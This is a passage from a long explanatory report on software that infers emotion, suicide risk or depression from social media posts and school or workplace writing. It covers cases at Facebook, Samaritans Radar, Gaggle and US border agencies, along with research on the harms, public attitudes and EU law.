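Platforms, schools, employers and government agencies all use software to analyze what people write, and some of it estimates emotion or suicide risk. There appears to be no public case of any of them scoring identified people for depression or another lasting condition. The programs are designed to detect quite different things, though news reports often describe them all as AI that monitors people's mental health.

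### What the software looks for

Keyword monitoring searches for listed words, and sentiment monitoring labels a text as positive, negative, angry or sad. Both judge one text at a time, although an operator can chart the labels over months. A suicide-risk alert warns of immediate danger and is meant to make somebody act within minutes or hours. A model of a lasting condition such as depression scores a person based on weeks or months of their writing.

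For the invented user who was awake until four, sentiment software would probably label the post about cancelling on friends as negative and the one about the bike lights as positive. A suicide-risk system should ignore all four posts, since none mentions death or self-harm. The word-count classifier gave the same posts a 38 per cent probability of depression.

The table shows what reporters, researchers and the organisations themselves have made public.

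| | Keyword or sentiment monitoring | Suicide-risk alerts | Scores for a lasting condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Yes, in Facebook's own research | Yes, at Facebook since 2017 | No known use |
| Schools | Yes | Yes | No known use, though one product name hints at an offer |
| Employers | Yes, mainly for groups of staff | No known use | No known use |
| Governments | Yes, in the United States | Police act on alerts from platforms and schools | No known use |

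### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched Radar on 29 October 2014 as a free add-on to Twitter. It emailed users whenever someone they followed tweeted one of a list of worrying words and phrases, with a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. In its launch announcement, Samaritans (2014) presented the app as a second chance to see a friend's call for help. Radar itself only matched phrases, but the list drew on work by researchers who had used machine learning to find out how people express suicidal thoughts on Twitter, according to Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014).

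The charity justified the app partly with a 2013 study, which found that suicide rates correlated with the rate of tweets from users who seemed to be at risk. This population-level correlation gives little reason to think that a particular phrase means the person who wrote it is in danger.

Samaritans Radar scanned people's tweets without their knowledge and alerted their followers, whereas De Choudhury and colleagues had imagined software that would warn the writer. Radar's privacy policy promised that the writer would never find out, according to HuffPost's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar*. A bully who followed someone could sign up as easily as a friend. An accurate alert would then do more damage than a false one, because the bully would learn when the person was most vulnerable.

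Critics also complained of a high error rate. Samaritans first suggested that people who objected could make their tweets private or ask to join a list of exempt accounts, according to Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help*. Some people did want the service. HuffPost's article mentions Ant Meads, who has depression and would have welcomed a system that told friends when his mood dropped. The article argues that the charity should have built a tool that people like Meads controlled.

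Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. The charity said it had deleted all the data. At the launch, one of its directors had argued that ignoring the subject of suicide would drive conversations about it underground. Critics feared the app would have the same effect, because people would censor their own tweets if they knew others might be monitoring them.

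### Facebook's suicide alerts

In 2017, Facebook began using machine learning to find suicidal posts. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that classifiers score a post and its comments by how closely they resemble cases that reviewers have already confirmed. A comment such as "Tell me where you are" suggests more urgent danger than "I'm here for you". Another model combines those scores with the day and hour of posting, and posts that seem risky enough go to a trained reviewer at the company, not to the user's followers.

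If the reviewer decides that the writer is at risk, Facebook shows the writer helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may contact the local authorities, who can visit the writer. Police in the United States call this visit a wellness check.

At first the classifiers flagged too many harmless posts for the reviewers to handle, because people use words like "kill" and "die" in jokes. The engineers improved the classifiers by training them on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless, many of which were complaints about homework. Reviewers are essential because suicidal posts are so rare. If people in real danger write 10 of every million posts, a classifier that catches nine of those and wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand would flag about 1,000 harmless posts along with the nine. Reviewers would read about 112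 posts for each one written by a person in danger. If the police responded to every flagged post without review, most of their visits would be unnecessary.

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports more than 100 wellness checks in one month, prompted by posts that the software had found. By September 2018 the total had passed 1,000. Facebook later said it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review. These figures count interventions but do not show how many of the people were in danger, or how many people in danger the software missed.

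The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) quotes an earlier statement by a Facebook product manager that the AI was more accurate than reports from users. Even if that was true, it concerns the system's precision, not its sensitivity.

Facebook's system for detecting suicide risk was scanning nearly every post, so it would have been estimating the risk of millions of people who had not asked for that. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, said in 2017 that the system would eventually be available worldwide "except the EU", Vice News reported. Becker's Hospital Review attributes the exception to the EU's strict privacy law.

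The system assesses posts, not whether the writer has a lasting illness. One of its engineers told Card that the team was not trying to make a mental health diagnosis. The system still shows that a platform can scan nearly everything its users post for signs of distress and send the police to the homes of a few of them.

### Software on school laptops

Pupils in the United States often write on laptops and accounts that belong to their school. Companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly sell software that scans this writing, both private writing and posts, for signs of danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, cites an estimate from *The New York Times* that nearly half of American schoolchildren may be monitored this way. Schools buy the software because they have too few staff to deal with a rise in youth suicide, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI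 Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024).

GoGuardian's first products kept pupils away from pornography. After a pupil at a school testing the software died by suicide, an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death, and the company built a system to look for signs of self-harm. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reports that the first version matched keywords and produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, so GoGuardian added AI.

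Gaggle works much as Facebook's system does, but its alerts go to the pupil's school. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes its use in Vancouver, Washington. An algorithm scans pupils' school accounts and devices around the clock and sends a screenshot of anything worrying to Gaggle's reviewers. If the reviewers think the problem may be serious, they alert the school, by telephone in urgent cases. If nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

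In the year to October 2024, alerts flagged nearly 2,200 Vancouver pupils, about one in ten. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction and poetry. One pupil at the school had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of these to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework, even though Gaggle's reviewers normally check alerts before sending them. The figures cover every kind of alert, including suspected nudity, so the share of false alarms among suicide-risk alerts could be higher or lower. One former pupil told Lurye that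 the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

Correct alerts can also harm pupils. Vancouver's files suggest that the software may have revealed to school staff that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or unsure of their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

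Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. During the case, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees because it had broken the state's public records law. A jury is due to hear the main claims in January 2027.

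These alerts all concern particular pieces of writing, but at least one company has marketed something that sounds more continuous. A report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2023), a privacy group, cites Aware, a product that Securly advertised as "Student Wellness Monitoring". The phrase hints that the software estimates how a pupil is doing over time, but it is weak evidence of what the software computes or how schools use it.

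### Do the alerts save lives?

Defenders of these systems argue that early warnings can help people who would otherwise have told nobody. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know about a child's distress until an alert arrives, and that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm. In another district, a pupil who may have been trafficked knew that staff read the alerts and used them to ask for help. Lawrence officials said their software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

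Some defenders also see value in mistaken alerts. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said an alert gave her a chance to meet pupils she did not know. That is a fair point when an alert leads to a conversation with a counsellor, but not when it leads to a police visit.

The largest claims come from Uttar Pradesh in northern India, where Meta has sent the police alerts about suicidal posts since 2022. Software or other users flag the posts. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that in one case the police reached a man's house seven minutes after receiving the alert, found him vomiting and took him to hospital.

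The police count of lives saved is harder to interpret. It was 1,915 from January 2023 to 20 January 2026, and The Tribune reported that it had reached 3,011 by 31 May 2026. The average rose from about 1.7 a day in the first period to 8.4 a day in the second. Meta may have sent many more alerts, or the police may have changed what they count. Some of the people the police reached would have survived without a visit, and others may have died later.

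Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that school monitoring software measurably lowers suicide rates. A 2023 RAND report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, though it concluded that monitoring could be useful for preventing suicide, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. To test whether monitoring reduces suicide, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without it. School districts could allow this by introducing the software in some schools a year earlier than in others, but because suicide is rare, the study would need a very large number of pupils.

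One of its authors, Benjamin Boudreaux, said that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, roughly the price of employing one more counsellor, and nobody has shown which would prevent more deaths.

### Messages at work

Employers can scan staff messages because the accounts belong to them. In February 2024, CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta Air Lines, Starbucks and other large companies used software from a firm called Aware (unrelated to Securly's product of the same name) to analyse messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. One tool measures how groups of employees feel, for example about a new company policy. Aware's chief executive said this tool could not identify individuals, although a separate one could name people whose messages contained threats or other risks the employer had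 defined in advance.

A group score may still reveal something about individuals if the group is small. Suppose a team of eight has an average mood score of 6 out of 10. One member goes on leave, and the average for the other seven is 6.5. If nobody else's mood has changed, the absent member's score must have been 2.5 (8 × 6 − 7 × 6.5). A manager could work that out without seeing individual scores. An employer could prevent this by reporting only on large groups.

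CNBC's report documents sentiment monitoring at work. It does not show any employer estimating which of its staff are depressed.

### Border and immigration agencies

The clearest examples of governments buying emotion-detection software come from the United States. US Customs and Border Protection spent about $3.4 million on software from the Australian company Fivecast between August 2019 and September 2022, according to documents in 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*. Fivecast's product, ONYX, can collect everything an account has posted on a platform and map the user's connections. Company material also shows charts of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time.

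The closest thing to a depression score in these records is a chart of one person's sadness over several months, which is a poor substitute. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that such tools "rely on junk science". The records show what CBP bought, but not whether its analysts ever used the emotion charts, or on whom.

CBP said it used the technology to analyse information about travellers who it believed might threaten public safety, national security or lawful travel and trade. In 2025 it added that it did not use ONYX for vetting or for processing travel applications. However, 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* reports that a May 2023 CBP contract document mentions improving the agency's "vetting capabilities". CBP may mean different things by "vetting", but it did not explain.

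Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, used a system called Giant Oak Search Technology. It ranked search results about a person from 0 to 100 by their relevance to the analyst's task, not by the person's mood, and analysts could then review posts that might be "derogatory" to the United States. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Database for Finding ‘Derogatory’ Online Speech* describes a 2016 pilot meant to monitor visitors' posts from the visa application until the end of their stay.

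In early 2025 ICE sought a contractor to monitor threats against it online. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) reported that the agency asked for counts of negative posts about it and for the use of "psychological profiles" to help find evidence of people's "proclivity for violence". The request closely resembled one from 2020 that had led to a $5.5 million contract. The 2025 request shows that ICE wanted judgements about people's psychology, but not that any contractor supplied them.

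From 1 October 2026 the State Department extended its review of visa applicants' online presence to foreign journalists and to Canadian and Mexican professionals working under the North American trade agreement. It told them to make all their social media profiles public, according to its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). The review already covered students, many temporary workers and fiancés of US citizens. The department says it is looking for people who may be inadmissible, including security threats. The announcement does not mention AI or mental health.

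A visa applicant who makes a profile public exposes any posts about sleeplessness or a breakdown to the visa officer and to anyone else who collects public posts. CBP has also proposed requiring five years of social media history from travellers who do not need a visa, according to the law firm Littler.

Three unions have challenged the monitoring in court. They allege that the government uses automated tools and AI to monitor the online expression of every noncitizen in the country (complaint summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025). The allegation is about political speech, particularly on university campuses.

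In *Stop the Chill* (October 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation says that sentiment surveillance by the government "is happening now". Its main examples are the US Postal Service's tracking of posts about protests in 2021, ICE's request for bids and a State Department announcement about student visas. Only the postal case clearly describes monitoring that had already happened, and all three concern opinions rather than mental health. The group wants Congress to stop law enforcement agencies that receive federal money from running sentiment analysis on whole populations. Such a ban might not cover an agency's use of a tool like ONYX on one chosen person.

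### From care to control

Monitoring that starts as a way to help people can become a way to control them without any change to the software. Alerts may go to new recipients, the operator may keep them after the emergency ends, or someone may combine them with other records.

There is good evidence that alerts reach new recipients. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. According to Lurye, 72 of them, about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation under a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health examination. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, but the figures do not show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

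In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke by a 13-year-old girl, and police arrested her the same morning. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". The case concerned a supposed threat, not the girl's mental health, but the same software scans for both.

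Facebook's most urgent alerts are meant for police, who may have no training to handle them. In one case in Uttar Pradesh, according to the fact-checking site BOOM, the officer who answered the alert had no script or manual and began by asking the man why he wanted to die.

Stored alerts can be exposed, as happened in Vancouver. Gaggle saved a screenshot with each alert, and the school district accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents that anyone with the link could open without a password. The documents included writing about depression, suicide and eating disorders. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It says it leaves the links open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly at night. There is no public evidence that anyone used an old alert against a pupil.

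There is good evidence that border agencies combine records about people. Motherboard reported that CBP's tool Babel X can link a person's posts to a Social Security number, employment history and location. In October 2025, ICE asked companies for help combining social media with commercial and police databases, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025). In January 2026, it asked what advertising technology companies could supply. An advertiser's guess about someone's state of mind could reach investigators this way, although nobody has reported this happening.

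Fivecast says it built ONYX in consultation with police and intelligence agencies; these tools did not grow out of suicide prevention. In schools, monitoring did shift from care to control when staff passed on alerts from software they had bought to protect pupils. There seems to be no public case of a suicide alert or depression score ending up in an immigration, insurance or employment file, but a police visit usually leaves a record, and the person visited has little say over who reads it later.

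Pseudonyms give Reddit users some protection, but the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has subpoenaed Reddit for the identities of users who criticised ICE. Reddit objected that the users were exercising their right to free speech, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. If Reddit can identify those critics, it can also identify people who post in its depression forum.

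## What harm can follow, and what do the people concerned say?

A depression score can hurt someone whether or not it is accurate, so better models would prevent only some of the harm. A wrong score may cost a healthy person money or lead to a police visit, while a correct one may reveal an illness that the person was hiding. People can also be harmed without being scored, if they believe that software is reading their posts and stop writing about how they feel.

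The table lists seven harms and the kind of evidence for each. Evidence of what people expect or fear does not show how often a harm happens.

| Harm | If the score is right | If the score is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of a condition the person kept private | Yes | No, though a false rumour may spread | Reports that school alerts revealed pupils' sexuality |
| Stigma | Yes | Yes | Accounts from people with a diagnosis, not a score |
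| Lost job, insurance or other opportunity | Yes | Yes | Insurers' use of posts and photographs, not scores |
| Manipulation at a weak moment | Yes | Less likely | Allegations about Facebook, and argument |
| Forced intervention | Yes | Yes | Documented after alerts from monitoring software |
| A changed view of oneself | Yes | Yes | Focus-group remarks and a study of body sensors |
| Silence about distress | Yes | Yes, and with no score at all | Stated intentions and anecdotes |

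### Exposure and stigma

Suppose someone has told two friends about their depression but nobody at work. A model infers it from their posts about sleep and cancelled plans, and the result reaches their manager. Neither friend broke a confidence, but the manager now knows something the person chose not to share at work.

Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, surveyed 183 social media users in the United Kingdom, most of whom had experienced depressive symptoms. Three quarters said they shared Facebook posts about their state of mind only with friends, and 11 per cent said they shared them publicly. An outside company would not see most of those posts, but Facebook would.

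Respondents also rated statements about software that looks for depression in Facebook posts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Worry about their privacy averaged 3.91, and the risk that people might be "outed" as depressed averaged 3.73. The claim that the software would increase stigma averaged only 3.10, just above the neutral 3. Respondents may have thought that the stigma already existed and that the software would expose more people to it.

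People with a diagnosis can describe that stigma. *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2016) reports on five focus groups with 26 American Twitter users, 16 of whom reported a professional diagnosis of depression. One of the 16, a man of 33, said that relatives still responded to his moods with "Oh, you sound cranky. Have you taken your meds?" Someone wrongly labelled could hear the same remark and would find the label hard to disprove, because relatives could take a denial as another symptom.

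*Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, an interview study, found that social media users saw even accurate inferences about their emotions as uncomfortable and as a threat to their control over their own lives. Andalibi and Buss (2020) reported similar concerns in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, for which they interviewed 13 American adults about software that infers emotions from posts. One participant compared such data to a therapist's notes. Others felt they would have less control over how an algorithm read them than over how another person did. People may not know that they have been given a depression score, and so may be unable to object to it as they could if someone misread them in conversation.

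### Lost opportunities and weak moments

A person loses a job or an insurance policy because of a score only if someone with power over them acts on it. One of Andalibi and Buss's participants, a 58-year-old woman with depression, said prediction did not particularly bother her in general, but it would bother her a lot if somebody with "direct power over me" began to treat her differently because of it.

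An employer who rejects an applicant because a model correctly inferred depression treats that person unfairly if the depression would not have affected their work. Wrong scores can also lead employers to reject people who are not depressed, like the overcharged applicants in the insurance example. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, so a lack of complaints would not show that the practice is rare.

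Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, surveyed 395 American adults about software marketed as able to detect workers' emotions. Respondents worried about their wellbeing, their standing at work and stigma. According to an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, 289 came from a representative panel and 106 from groups the researchers thought more likely to be harmed, including people living with mental illness. The survey covers every kind of emotion detection, and respondents' fear of losing status doesn't show how many people have lost it.

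Manipulating people when they are vulnerable usually requires a roughly accurate estimate of their mental state. An advertisement for weight-loss pills is more likely to work on someone who has just deleted a photo of themselves than on someone who is content. Another of Andalibi and Buss's participants called it harmful to advertise expensive goods to people who feel "super vulnerable". Outdated estimates can also do harm. One participant imagined an advertisement about overcoming heroin addiction reaching someone who had moved on from that period and pulling them back into a bad state of mind.

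The participant with depression also described a feedback loop: when she feels low she is drawn to gloomy articles, the platform learns that she reads them and shows her more, and she feels worse and keeps reading. A feed that learns only from clicks could produce this loop without a depression score, so a rule against scoring people's mental health would not stop it.

The evidence for the loop is thin. In a 2012 experiment, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts in people's feeds, which shifted the share of positive or negative words they wrote by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. This suggests a feed can slightly influence what people express, but not that it can deepen a depression over months. The participant suspected that her feed was already deepening her depression, but neither she nor the researchers could check.

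### Unwanted help

The police visits and hospitalisations that followed monitoring alerts may have saved some people. But an alert can correctly detect distress in someone who is not in danger. Most people with depression do not need an emergency response, so even if every depression score were correct, most visits to people with high scores would be unnecessary.

In *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, Roemmich and Andalibi (2021) asked people how they would feel about a platform using inferred emotions to support them. One participant, who had depression, thought it could be good as long as nobody forced it on her. Another, who had been suicidal, remembered Google showing a hotline number in response to searches about suicide and said it had not seemed very effective.

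Several participants accepted intervention when someone might die. One argument for software is that it would flag people whom friends ignore, because it would keep processing posts that friends stop reading. In one of Mikal and colleagues' focus groups, a man admitted that he unfollowed people who posted vaguely that their lives were terrible, and a woman wished for an "eye-roll button".

Being told about one's own mood can also change it. A 24-year-old woman in one of the depression groups said that if she got a message saying an algorithm thought she was feeling low, it might make her feel lower. People may also believe a wrong message. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports a survey of 188 people, many of whom expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively. It also reports a study of how feedback from such a system influences the way people perceive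 their own emotions. Those systems used body sensors, so it is unclear whether a score computed from posts would have as much influence, though a platform that seems to know everything about its users might be persuasive.

The effect could also be good. One of Ford and colleagues' respondents pointed out that it is easy to have depression without recognising it. Focus-group members with depression liked the idea of a therapist using their tweets, with their consent, to chart their moods between appointments, because they found it hard to say how long they had felt a certain way. The therapist could discuss the chart with the patient and discard it if it was wrong.

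### Silence

People can fall silent just because they think someone is watching. Andalibi and Buss asked participants what they would do if they knew a platform was inferring their emotions. A 22-year-old man said he would probably delete his account. Another participant expected to post "more vague things" and perhaps try to game the algorithm. Others said they would be more careful or switch to text messages.

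Andalibi and Buss studied attitudes, not behaviour, and they note that people may not act as they predict. One participant said she liked Facebook and had too many friends there to give it up. The lawyer's requirement that disability claimants close or lock down their profiles is some evidence of changed behaviour, but his clients had a particular reason to worry.

Ford and colleagues asked people how much they posted when their mood was very low. Of the 44 who answered, 33 said they posted less than usual, 6 the same and 5 more. They were describing the effect of low mood, so the result doesn't show that fear of monitoring makes people post less. It also relies on people's memories of their own behaviour, and the earlier Twitter and Facebook studies disagree on whether depressed people post less.

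In the same small group, 31 of the 44 people appreciated support from friends on social media when they felt low, but only five said they posted specifically to seek it. If monitoring discouraged those five from posting, they would lose support they had sought, and other people in distress would lose the chance to read their posts. Andalibi and Buss argue that the loss would be worst for marginalised people who may not find support anywhere else.

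The model would also become less accurate if depressed people stopped posting. In the earlier example, a tool screened 10,000 adults and flagged 800 of the 1,000 who were depressed, along with 1,350 who were not. Suppose 200 of the depressed people stop posting because they know about the tool, and it cannot score them. It then flags 640 of the remaining 800 and still makes 1,350 false alarms, so its precision falls from 37 to 32 per cent. The figure of 200 is invented, but precision would fall whenever depressed people withdrew at a higher rate than others. Announcing a screening programme could therefore drive away some of the people it was meant to help, while keeping it secret would mean screening them without their consent.

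### Whose score, and for what?

Ford and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on what people will accept. They ran their online survey from February to October 2018 and advertised it through mental health charities such as Mind and Samaritans, paid social media advertisements and university mailing lists. Before the final questions, they explained that software might work out from Facebook content whether a user was depressed, in order to provide information about services. The results were:

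- 60 per cent (96 of 160) supported the use of such software in general.
- 44 per cent (69 of 157) would consent to the analysis of their own posts.
- 15 per cent (24 of 157) would be comfortable with it without their explicit consent.

The questions began with the condition "If this technique is shown to work well", so the 60 per cent figure measures support for an accurate tool. Current models may not meet that condition.

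The drop from 60 to 44 per cent suggests that some people approve of monitoring for others but not for themselves. Similarly, some participants in Roemmich and Andalibi's interviews disliked the idea for themselves but thought it might help people with no family to turn to.

The difference between 44 and 15 per cent matters a great deal to anyone planning a screening programme. If 44 per cent of the depressed people in the earlier example consented, the tool would find 352 of the 1,000, compared with 800 if it scanned everyone. The best argument for scanning without asking is that it would find the other 448. However, few of Ford and colleagues' respondents were comfortable with being scanned without consent, and the programme would lose some of its advantage if people discovered it and stopped posting.

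Respondents' comfort with the analysis of Facebook posts varied only a little with who was behind it. On a five-point scale, it averaged 2.44 for advertising by brands and businesses, 2.76 for health advice from bodies such as the National Health Service and 2.79 for services from mental health charities. All three averages are on the uncomfortable side of neutral. Even when a charity pays for the advertisement, Facebook would analyse the posts and hold the result, and many written comments expressed distrust of Facebook. One respondent predicted that the company would "sell the information to anyone", with consequences for insurance and credit ratings.

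They were also less comfortable with a human analysing their posts for depression (2.25) than with an algorithm doing it (2.68). That is awkward for suicide-prevention systems, which need human reviewers to read people's posts and catch the software's mistakes, including false alarms.

Mikal and colleagues found much more acceptance of population-level estimates. Most participants did not mind researchers using public tweets to track depression rates, as long as the results were anonymous and combined, and one compared it to fluoride in drinking water. They worried mostly about someone picking out individuals. Andrew McStay found the same divide in a national survey in the United Kingdom, which Andalibi and Buss cite. The survey covered emotion recognition in six settings, including social media. About 31 per cent were comfortable if the data were anonymous and 8 per cent if the inference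 was linked to them, while 51 per cent were uncomfortable.

Some focus-group participants thought that no one could access old tweets, so their acceptance was not fully informed about what others could collect.

The recipient's interests explain much of the variation in people's views. One participant in the focus groups would give researchers free access to tweets, make advertisers pay and give the government nothing. Roemmich and Andalibi's participants doubted that a company would put their welfare ahead of its profits, and one contrasted resources for someone in an acute crisis with "here's a weight loss pill". A therapist is supposed to use a score to help the patient, whereas an insurer with the same score gains if it justifies a higher price or a refused claim.

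These studies are more useful for learning why people hold their views than for measuring how common those views are. Roemmich and Andalibi's 13 participants match Andalibi and Buss's in gender, race and education, so the two papers appear to draw on the same interviews and should count as one sample. Nine of the 13 were women, nearly all had attended college, and the researchers chose people who had already posted about emotional experiences. Four were not entirely uncomfortable with emotion recognition, but this doesn't show that about a third of Americans feel that way. Mikal and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit, and their participants were mostly men, with an average age of 27.

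Ford and colleagues' sample was larger but also unrepresentative. About 62 per cent had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to make them think of seeking help, so the survey is useful for learning what people likely to be flagged think, but not for estimating national opinion. In March 2018, while the survey was open, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data, which may have made answers more hostile. People who distrust online data collection may also have avoided an online survey, which would have made the results less hostile. Even a random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the 60 and 44 per cent figures.

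Newer surveys are larger but less specific. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), nearly 600 Americans rated their comfort with emotion recognition in 11 settings, including social media, job interviews and border control. Comfort was low in all of them, even health care, which scored highest. People were somewhat less uneasy about software that detects happiness or surprise.

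By contrast, *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* found that 49 per cent of a nationally representative American sample thought AI might benefit mental health care. The question concerned AI in general within a patient's own care, not software that reads posts, so the result should not count as public support for monitoring.

### Who bears more of the harm

Children and teenagers are among the most closely monitored people, yet these studies hardly asked them. Ford and colleagues surveyed nobody under 16, and the interviews and focus groups included only adults. The youngest survey respondents, aged 16 to 24, were unusually favourable, with 85 per cent supporting the software and 70 per cent saying they would have consented. But there were only 24 of them, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether the difference between age groups was due to chance.

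Unlike a willing 20-year-old, a 13-year-old whose school scans a compulsory laptop cannot easily refuse, and adults decide who hears about an alert. One interviewee worried that parents would use emotion recognition to monitor their children. A label given in childhood also has more years in which to resurface in a job or insurance application, though this is an inference from how long records can last, not an observed pattern.

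People who already have a diagnosis could benefit from earlier help, but they also have more to lose. Monitoring may discourage them from using online support they rely on, and relatives or employers may mistake ordinary irritability for illness. In the UK survey, 41 per cent of those who had experienced depression would have consented to the analysis of their posts, compared with just over 52 per cent of other respondents. The gap was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that experience of depression makes people more wary.

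Groups for whom the models err more face the same risk of false flags, with less chance that the software will detect when they need help. Depression models have done particularly badly on Black Americans' Facebook posts. In the survey on AI in mental health care, Black participants' odds of expecting a benefit were 1.76 times those of other participants. If services used today's models, they could disappoint some of the people most open to them. Roemmich and Andalibi are also particularly concerned about police intervention in mental health crises among racial and ethnic minorities in the United States, for whom a false alarm may be more dangerous.

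Some people are wrongly labelled because of their work. One of Ford and colleagues' respondents worked with vulnerable young people and kept receiving irrelevant advertisements because of the articles they read and the groups they joined. The classifier trained on a schizophrenia charity's followers made a similar mistake. Carers, counsellors and campaigners write about illness more than most people do, so a model could give them high scores. A doctor could correct the mistake with a question or two, but an advertiser or insurer would have little reason to ask.

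## What does the law already forbid?

In the European Union, a company that infers depression from someone's public posts and acts on the result is probably breaking data protection law, even if the inference is wrong. In the United States, whether this is legal depends on what the company does with the score, who buys it and which state the person lives in. No court or regulator in either place appears to have ruled on a depression score computed from posts, so lawyers have to apply general rules.

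Suppose a woman posts publicly under her own name and has never mentioned depression online. Without asking her permission, a company copies her posts and runs them through a model, which gives her an 80 per cent probability of depression. The company could use the score to choose advertisements for her, or sell it to a life insurer or an employer. The law protects her much better if she lives in Lyon than if she lives in Seattle.

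### When a guess counts as health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to have a legal basis for using any information about an identifiable person. Article 9 forbids them to use special category data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. For most businesses the only realistic exception is explicit consent, a clear statement in which the person agrees to that particular use.

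Two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, make it hard for the company to argue that it holds no health data, only remarks about sleepless nights and a guess.

Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. Part of each declaration went online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Most readers can infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the Court held that publishing the name involved special category data.

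Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, concerned Facebook's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. Germany's competition authority had ordered the company to stop linking these data to users' accounts without consent. The Court held that if such data reveal special-category information, Article 9 applies even if the information is incorrect and the company did not want it. So a company can't avoid Article 9 by admitting that its model is often wrong.

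Neither case involved a probability. The Court came closer in October 2024, in Case C-21/23, when it held that customers' orders for medicines from a German pharmacy on Amazon were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. It has not said how probable an inference must be to count as health data. A company could argue that a score of 12 per cent reveals nothing, because roughly that share of adults are depressed anyway. That argument is reasonable for an accidental inference, but weak for a company that computes the score in order to treat high scorers differently.

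The company's best remaining defence is the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", since anyone can read the posts. The Court interpreted this exception narrowly in C-252/21. Clicking "Like" or "Share" makes information public in this sense only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people. The woman in Lyon chose to publish her remarks about sleep, but not the conclusion that she is depressed, which the company produced. If she had announced a diagnosis, the exception might cover the announcement, but the company would still need an ordinary legal basis for using it.

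Selling the score would not free the company from responsibility either. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the buyer relies heavily on it.

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 9. The company must normally tell the woman within a month that it has obtained data about her. But a company that ignores Article 9 is unlikely to send that notice, and without it she may never know she has grounds for a complaint.

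### Advertisements on platforms

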